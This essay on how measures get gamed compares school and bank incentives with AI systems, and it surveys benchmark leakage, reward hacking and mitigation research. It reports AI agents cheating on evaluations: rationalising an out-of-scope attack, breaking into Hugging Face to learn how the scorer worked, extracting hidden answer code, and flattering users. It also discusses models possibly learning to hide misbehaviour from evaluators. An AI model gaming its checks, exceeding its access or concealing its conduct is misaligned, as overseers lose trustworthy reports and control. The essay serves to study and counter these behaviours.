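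A teacher normally cares about her pupils before anyone offers her a bonus, and that limits how far she will go to earn it. An AI system has no such loyalty to the goal unless its developers have managed to train it in, though it has learned from a great deal of human writing and from earlier training. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was wrong or outside their instructions, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent that Acemoglu quotes acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Wells Fargo staff who called their own practices "gaming" presumably also knew what they were doing.

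AI systems are in some ways easier to investigate than people or companies. The agents wrote out their attempts at deception openly, while nobody could read the Chicago teachers' thoughts. OpenAI could also repeat the same evaluation with different instructions and see what changed, which isn't possible with a bank.

### Will better models and checkers solve the problem?

There is a good case that better scoring and monitoring will reduce the exploitation of flawed scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models trained on more comparisons withstood more optimization pressure. OpenAI reports that it has fixed the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. Developers can also remove impossible tasks once they identify them, which in ExploitGym would have eliminated most of what drew agents to the message board. In early tests, OpenAI found that a second model reviewing the agents'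 actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If AI systems become better at judging work, checkers should improve along with the systems they check.

So far the improvement has been uneven. Wang and colleagues cite a study of reward models that reason before giving a score. In tests, these judged answers better than ordinary reward models did, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train a system. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of twelve leading models in which flattery increased with capability, apparently because more capable models are better at working out what the user already thinks.

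A stricter check does not always lead to honest work. The agents at OpenAI assumed that the scorer was stricter than it was and tried to defeat it. This is a strong argument for making sure that tasks have honest solutions. It is only a weak argument against strict checks on tasks that do, since doing the work may be easier than defeating the check.

OpenAI's record of fixing hacks is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the hacks the company has noticed. When OpenAI went back through the records after the break-in, it found new ways the models had gamed their training tasks, and it found that cheating had risen over those runs.

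## Do AI benchmarks still measure ability once laboratories compete on them?

ExploitGym, on which OpenAI's agents tried to cheat, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing AI models. Benchmarks are the AI industry's shared standard of value. Companies cite the scores in press releases, and investors use them to justify valuations (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). Benchmark results can also redirect the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a 1987 speech test helped dry up funding for AI, and how one program's success on the image test ImageNet in 2012 set off the current boom.

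Laboratories therefore have strong reasons to aim for high scores, and a score can rise without a matching rise in ability. The laboratory may have trained its model on the test's own questions, or prepared it narrowly for that style of question. It may have tested many versions and published only the best result, or the model may have fooled the grader.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug. It must write a fix that passes hidden automatic tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had removed badly designed problems from a larger collection. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model.

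In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws. Some tests, for instance, required a particular function name that the fault report didn't mention. The flawed problems made up about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

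Faulty tests like these hold scores down, but they also make leaked answers more useful, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its written reasoning a setting that the tests required but the fault report didn't mention, and the software version that had probably introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report for at least some problems.

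Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the answers, though, and OpenAI did not estimate how much leaks had raised any model's score. Such an estimate would be hard to make. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect leaked test items.

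OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks broken, and a review by software engineers found 34.1 per cent. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a lenient test that let incomplete work pass, roughly a quarter of all tasks had strict tests or poor instructions that could cause a competent programmer to fail. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

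A model that scores 80.3 per cent has probably passed some of these tasks too. It could have guessed what the tests required or copied the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

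### Preparing for the style of question

A laboratory can raise its model's score by training it on material similar to the test items, without using the items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leakage and do not regard it as malpractice. But they argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers did more of this training.

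A search for leaked questions would not detect tuning in which developers choose training documents that resemble benchmark questions. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models trained this way averaged 62.4 when the documents resembled the test questions and 62.3 when they resembled separate practice questions. Removing leaked test material lowered the average by only 0.2.

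If the extra training also helps with other tasks, the model has gained ability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

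Arena, which operates the website, objects in *Our response* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge, so a gain on it does not prove a gain with the site's human voters. Singh and colleagues note that the two sets of results are 98.6 per cent correlated. But two quantities can correlate closely even when efforts to raise one do not raise the other, as Baker showed for employees' bonuses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about ArenaHard but only suggestive about the website.

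### Publishing the best of 27 versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Laboratories could test unreleased versions there and publish a score only for the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

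If 27 versions of a model are identical and luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a laboratory that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

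The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena says such figures depend on how much spread the researchers assumed. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades to nothing as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Arena runs the site and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

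Arena is right that the effect of luck fades, but some of the gain can last if the versions differ. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a laboratory find its best model, which is reasonable as long as the voters want what other users want. The programmer Simon Willison objects that letting laboratories hide their failed attempts encourages gaming and withholds useful information. Arena has promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the laboratory tested more than ten versions at once.

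Laboratories can also choose favourable test conditions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis of SWE-bench Verified results by the research organisation Epoch AI. Changing the software that gives a model its tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

### One model, three estimates

Buntz reports that a Berkeley team's test agent scored 100 per cent on six of eight major benchmarks without solving any tasks. The team set out to expose weak graders, but commercial models also exploit such graders without being told to.

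METR (2026) met this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted such attempts:

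| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Ignoring the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, though those scores could have some of the same weaknesses.

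The UK's AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

### Why a ranking can outlast its scores

Scores can be badly inflated and still put models in the right order, as with schools that all drill their pupils equally.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the main case for trusting rankings more than scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), he acknowledges that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of the book, rankings carry over to new data surprisingly well, while scores do not. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, and retrained the important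 models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

That is good evidence that competition on ImageNet had picked out better designs. It is weaker evidence about today's language models, because retraining from scratch removes anything a model has memorised, while buyers use the trained model, including whatever it has memorised.

When Scale AI introduced a harder coding test in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the four language models that led on SWE-bench Verified also led on the new test, with much lower scores. Some of the drop reflects the new test's difficulty rather than leaks in the old one. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, correcting for the length of answers cut scores by about 12 to 15 points but left all nine models in the same order. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' missing scores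 from their other results. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. This suggests that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, though a laboratory could also be tuning for many tests at once.

Close rankings are much less stable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with reworded instructions. Any two wordings put about 84 per cent of pairs of models in the same order on the overall score. In the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, a tiny change in score could move a model several places. Like law schools ranked 50th and 51st, two such models may not differ in any way that matters to the person choosing between them.

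Rankings also become unreliable if some laboratories tune much harder than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) therefore gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, according to Paper Notes' summary of the study, agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Two benchmarks thus typically ranked about 88 per cent of model pairs in the same order, up from 76 per cent.

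This method compares what models could do after equal preparation, which helps someone who plans to train a model further. A customer who will use the model as sold needs to know how it performs without that training. The method also requires training every model, which outsiders often cannot do, and it would not stop a model from attacking the grader.

Landgrebe and Smith use the audits of coding benchmarks to support their view that machines cannot reach general human intelligence. The audits are a good reason to distrust particular scores, but an unreliable measure of an ability cannot show that the ability is absent. The rankings are also stable, which suggests that the tests measure something real.

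A buyer who wants the best available model needs only a correct ranking, but a regulator who needs to know whether a model can hack into a power station needs an accurate measure of how capable it is. The top-ranked model may be unable to do it, or the ten best may all be able to. Leaks, tuning and cheating distort this measure more than they distort the ranking.

### Would inquiry work better than scores?

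In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that oversight of AI relies too much on benchmarks and should proceed through learning and inquiry. They say evaluators and laboratories face the same competitive pressures, so a model may behave very differently in tests and in use. They think the measurement trap is worse for AI than for schools because benchmarks feed directly into the reward that a model learns to raise, with no teacher or manager in between to resist.

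The last point is accurate where developers use a benchmark's tasks and grader in training, but it is too strong as a general description. A model does not normally learn from a test while taking it, and its developers decide what to train it on next. The SWE-bench answers probably leaked through ordinary training on public code, which can happen without anyone using the benchmark as a reward.

METR's experience supports the case for inquiry. Its examples of cheating and the incident reports it received from OpenAI were more informative than any of its three estimates. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less, because they might have learned to hide it. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a laboratory's internal systems to tell whether models had become more honest or better at avoiding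 detection.

Inquiry has its own weaknesses. Buyers cannot easily compare forty long reports. Outsiders also have to trust the investigators' judgement, which is the kind of trust Porter thought officials used numbers to replace. Investigators may also depend on the company they are investigating. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

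## How can a measure be kept useful when people or machines act on it?

Investigators can examine a few schools or AI models closely, but they can't check every lesson or answer, so institutions will keep relying on measures. The right remedy depends on why a measure fails. Averaging several tests reduces the effect of luck, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure, but it doesn't stop a teacher from altering answer sheets. An audit may catch the teacher, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck.

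### Several measures at once

Suppose luck typically moves a pupil's test score by 5 points. If luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the next, the average of four tests is typically off by 2.5 points, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If errors on different tests have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because every test rewards fast writing, the average of four is typically off by about 4 points, and adding more tests would never reduce the error below about 3.5.

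Extra measures protect against gaming when the methods used to game one don't also raise the others. In the first school test example, six weeks of past papers raised the pupil's score by 12 points and real command by 1. If half of the school's budget depended on an oral exam that past papers don't help with, the same six weeks would raise the combined score by only about 6.5 points. A second written test in the same style would also rise by 12, so the incentive would stay the same. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't protect against cheating if they can cheat in all of them, and it takes more time away from lessons.

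Extra measures can also cover neglected parts of the goal. A formula that is half reading and half arithmetic gives no weight to art, so adding even a crude measure, such as hours of art teaching, may stop a school from dropping the subject. But extra measures also make the formula more complex. Teachers may no longer know what to concentrate on, and the designers have to work out how people could game each new measure.

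### Measures closer to the goal

A measure that is heavily optimised needs to be most accurate among the best candidates. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on training language models, demonstrates this with reward models that rank some answers in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reward model reverses the order of the best tenth and another reverses the order of the worst tenth. Both have a correlation of 0.998 with true quality. But a developer who picks the top-scoring answer from a very large number will get one with a true quality of about 0.9 using the first model and about 1 using the second.

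The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the high-quality answers correctly, and proposes scoring answers with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. But its theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover the common fault of a reward model preferring the longer of two equally good answers.

Before adopting a measure, designers can also ask how they would game it. The Dutch charity in Kenya did this, though its penalty for absence gave teachers an easy way to raise their scores. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns against adding a rule for every trick. A school that counts hours in the classroom discourages teachers from planning lessons. If it then requires a fixed number of planning hours, teachers can no longer choose the activity that would help their pupils most.

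Replacing a measure regularly gives people less time to learn its weaknesses, which is one reason examiners write new questions each year. But pupils can still study the usual style of question, and a new measure may have unnoticed faults. SWE-Bench Pro lasted only a few months as the recommended replacement for a broken coding benchmark. Frequent replacement also makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

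### Random audits

A random audit lets a ministry discourage cheating without checking everyone. Suppose that altering answer sheets earns a teacher a bonus of £1,000, that the ministry retests one class in twenty, and that a retest exposes cheating 60 per cent of the time. The ministry then catches 3 per cent of cheats, so the penalty must be about £33,000 to stop cheating from paying on average. Retesting half of the classes would reduce the necessary penalty to about £3,300 but cost ten times as much.

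A severe penalty also greatly harms anyone the ministry wrongly accuses. An audit of this kind discourages only falsification, not teaching to the test, because pupils who have practised the right style of question will do well on the retest too.

### Undisclosed weights

A ministry can publish what it measures without revealing how much each measure will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service exams in 1830, because candidates who do not know what the examiners will ask have to study everything. Bevan and Hood made the same argument for English hospitals in 2004.

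Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this is worth doing. They extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to a worker who knows something the employer doesn't. Suppose a teacher finds either basic skills or reasoning 20 per cent more tiring to teach, but only she knows which. An hour spent on either adds an average of one point to the score on the matching test.

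If a school pays a teacher £10 for each point on tests in two subjects, she spends 10 hours on the subject she finds easier and none on the other. The school would like to pay more for the subject she finds harder but doesn't know which it is. If it lets her choose between two pay schemes, she has reason to choose the one that pays extra for the subject she finds easier. Some teachers find one subject easier and some the other, and Ederer and colleagues proved that no set of schemes with fixed, published rates can get both kinds of teacher to work on both subjects.

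Now the school announces that a coin toss will decide which test pays £22 a point and which pays nothing, and that she will learn the result only after doing the work. If she dislikes risk moderately, by their formula she would spend about 5 hours on the easier subject and 4.2 on the harder one, because neglecting either could cost her a lot of money. A teacher who disliked risk a tenth as much would spend 9.1 hours on the easier subject and 0.8 on the harder one, and one who did not mind risk would spend no time on the harder subject.

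The school has to compensate her for the uncertainty. If luck typically moves each test result by 3 points, she needs about £22 for the risk under the coin toss, compared with £9 under the published rates. Secrecy is therefore not worth its cost if the school already knows which subject she finds easier, if her dislike of risk is too weak, or if the school cares little about balance. It works best when she only slightly prefers one subject, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the tests are accurate.

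This result is theoretical and covers only pay schemes in which each point ends up earning a fixed amount. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that openness can be harmful. One study found that public report cards for American hospitals increased gaming, such as avoiding very ill patients, and left patients worse off. But that is evidence against publishing hospitals' results, not for hiding the weights.

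Keeping a measure secret also gives people a reason to find out how it works. *Building less-flawed metrics* points out that they can work it out from who gets rewarded, or persuade an insider to reveal it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly because they were unsure how the scorer worked.

The main objection to secrecy is that it is unfair. A teacher cannot challenge a decision if she does not know the basis for it, and an official who chooses the weights afterwards can favour a friend. The coin toss partly answers this, because the school publishes both possible formulas and the odds in advance, and no one has any discretion. But her pay for the same work still depends on the toss. She would expect £110 if the test in her easier subject counts and £92 if the other one does.

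### Weaker incentives and human judgement

A fixed wage gives a teacher no financial reason to game a test, and in the multitask model it can be better than any bonus. In Chicago, signs of cheating became more common when the penalties for low scores increased. But weakening incentives also sacrifices real gains, such as those made by the Indian pupils whose teachers received bonuses.

As a compromise, an employer can reward people for reaching a standard but pay nothing extra for going beyond it. *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests that salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a set number of sales are less likely to steal credit from one another or push customers too hard. But those just below the standard still have a strong reason to cheat, and those above it may stop trying. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours airline crews may work, airlines began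 scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, according to a safety specialist the paper cites.

It is also hard to keep incentives weak once a number exists. Britain introduced a phonics check to find six-year-olds who were likely to struggle with reading. It was useful for that, but officials soon began to use the results to judge teachers and schools.

Supervisors or colleagues can also judge the work. A programmer who reads a colleague's code can notice that it is careless, which a count of finished tasks would miss. But people can win good ratings by flattering the rater, and colleagues who compete for the same bonus money have a reason to mark one another down. A supervisor may also give everyone similar ratings to avoid arguments, or favour friends. Public bodies adopted fixed rules partly to prevent such favouritism. Human judgement can also reward flattery in AI training,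 as it did when the GPT-4o update flattered users whose approval counted towards the reward.

### Stopping early

Developers can apply less optimisation pressure to an AI system, but they cannot put it on a fixed wage, because they use the reward to train it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more pressure makes the results worse. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one peak as the pressure increases. In the invented example based on the gold-model experiments, the peak came when the reward model chose from about 150 answers.

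This suggests that a developer can gradually increase the number of answers to choose from, have people judge a sample at each step, and stop when quality begins to fall, without worrying about missing a higher peak further on. The procedure works only if the judges can recognise true quality. If they also prefer padded answers, their ratings will keep rising after the answers start getting worse.

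### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

A more formal way to limit the pressure is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described in a 2016 paper. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do in a situation, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by the measure and chooses at random from the best fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it chooses from the top tenth.

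This limits the expected harm. The top tenth has a total probability of 0.1 in ordinary behaviour. Choosing only from that tenth makes each action in it ten times as likely and rules out all the others. For any action, therefore:

chance under the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × ordinary chance

Multiplying both sides by the harm that the action does, and adding up over all actions, gives:

expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × ordinary expected harm

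Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 causes £1 million of damage, an average of £100 per action. If a system picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth of these actions (q = 0.1), the expected damage is at most £1,000, reached when all the damaging actions are in that tenth. With q = 0.01, the limit rises to £10,000. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are damaging. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might cause £1 million of damage every time.

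The bound is not enough when ten times the ordinary harm is still too much, as it might be for a system that runs a nuclear plant. It also weakens quickly over repeated choices. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three decisions in a row, a harmful sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as it would be under ordinary behaviour. The bound is also useful only if the ordinary behaviour is reasonably safe.

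Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified another condition, that any unmeasured benefits must be small. Suppose that half of ordinary actions have an unmeasured benefit of £100 and the other half an unmeasured cost of £100. The average cost is zero, so a limit of ten times the average is also zero. But if the harmful half scores higher on the measure, the quantilizer will choose only harmful actions and lose £100 each time. If the unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large, there is no guarantee.

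Low harm does not guarantee a useful result either, because with heavy-tailed errors the highest scorers may be no better than average.

Carey tested quantilizers in three small simulations with flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat a simpler remedy, imitating the human demonstrations without ranking them, only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

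Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use with language models, has a similar bound. Choosing the best of ten answers can make any particular answer at most ten times as likely.

### Penalties for moving away from a trusted policy

A policy, such as a trained language model, is a rule for choosing actions. The usual KL penalty for moving away from a trusted policy can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, because the penalty stays very small if the policy gives greatly overrated answers rarely enough.

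Capping the KL divergence allowed in training does not solve this. Kwa and colleagues argue that training under a cap will probably use the allowed divergence to make the system's rare errors more extreme, because that raises the reward more than improving its ordinary answers does.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence. If P(x) is the probability of x under the new policy and Q(x) its probability under the trusted one, this divergence is the sum over all x of:

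P(x)² ÷ Q(x)

minus 1. In the earlier example where training raised the chance of an overrated answer from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000, the KL penalty was only about 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, and the new penalty uses its square root, which is about 10,000.

The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation, and theirs also compares how often the policies end up in each situation. This matters in one of their simulations, where a system that gives insulin to diabetic patients is rewarded partly for saving money. The system can stay close to the trusted policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

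Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true improvement. With gains measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and r for the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × divergence)) ÷ r

Suppose r is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9. The true reward has then risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If the divergence grows to 4 while the proxy gain reaches only 1.1, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound holds without any assumption about independence or tails, but it requires that the new policy do only things the trusted one sometimes does. Developers also have to estimate r by judging the true quality of a sample of ordinary behaviour.

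The table shows the true reward in four of their five test settings, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| New penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
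| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was shorter journeys. Without a penalty, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could go faster, and drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Both penalties prevented this. The new penalty's advantage was clearest in the glucose simulation, where the usual penalty did not improve on the trusted policy.

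For the chatbot, the results of the two penalties differed by 0.13, less than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The true reward there was the score of a larger reward model, not human judgement. The chatbot also gives one answer at a time, so comparing situations adds nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues expect their method to matter more for AI agents that take many steps, but they did not test it on any language model that does so. For every penalty, the table uses the strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer normally cannot see the true reward.

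More recent methods correct the score where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the language model's typical ones, then selects the highest-scoring of n answers. This works if the deduction is small for ordinary good answers and large for strange ones, but it could also penalise an excellent, unusual answer. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below, so an error that puts an answer on the wrong side of the average pushes training in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives less weight to answers where such an error is likely, and in the results the paper charts, true reward kept improving.

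### Treating the stated reward as evidence

All of these methods maximise the stated reward, within limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in summer and rewards it for arriving quickly, without mentioning ice. In winter, the robot can save 10 minutes by crossing an icy path. It starts with even odds that the designer regards crossing ice as harmless or as bad as a 100-minute delay. Because the tests involved no ice, the designer would have written the same reward with either view, so the reward doesn't change those odds. The expected harm from crossing is therefore equivalent to a 50-minute delay, which outweighs the 10 minutes saved, so the robot goes round.

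If the tests had included ice, its absence from the reward would be evidence that the designer thought it harmless. A designer who thought so might leave ice out 95 per cent of the time. One who thought it dangerous might leave it out only 5 per cent of the time, because the robot's behaviour in the tests would have revealed the mistake. The chance that the designer thinks ice dangerous then falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss from crossing falls to 5 minutes, so the robot crosses.

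According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a robot of this kind can also ask its user about situations where it is very uncertain, but the user then needs a clear explanation of what the robot is uncertain about.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the inference assumes the designer chose a reward that produces nearly the best possible behaviour in the test environment. If the designer was careless, the robot will treat the reward as stronger evidence than it is. The robot also needs a range of possible true rewards to start from. If none of them scores ice differently from wet pavement, it will cross the ice without hesitating. If the range is too wide, it may avoid everything new or ask too many questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the method helped reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking, but they tested it on simulated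 decision problems rather than language models.

### Telling a language model not to cheat

Language models can read instructions, so developers can also state their intentions directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games where researchers could check whether a model had cheated. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Prompts that put the models under stress made little difference.

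Cheating generally became more common as the tasks got harder, as it did among OpenAI's agents. Models that kept a memory from one game to the next tended to cheat again once they had started. Clearing a model's memory after it cheats might therefore be an easy precaution, though it needs testing.

Better learning methods may not be enough if the score itself is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid-based safety tests for language models. Its results suggest that the usual technical fixes, which help a system try more options and work out which action earned a reward, may not prevent reward hacking by themselves. A system that gets better at finding rewarded actions will also get better at finding those the designer rewarded by mistake.
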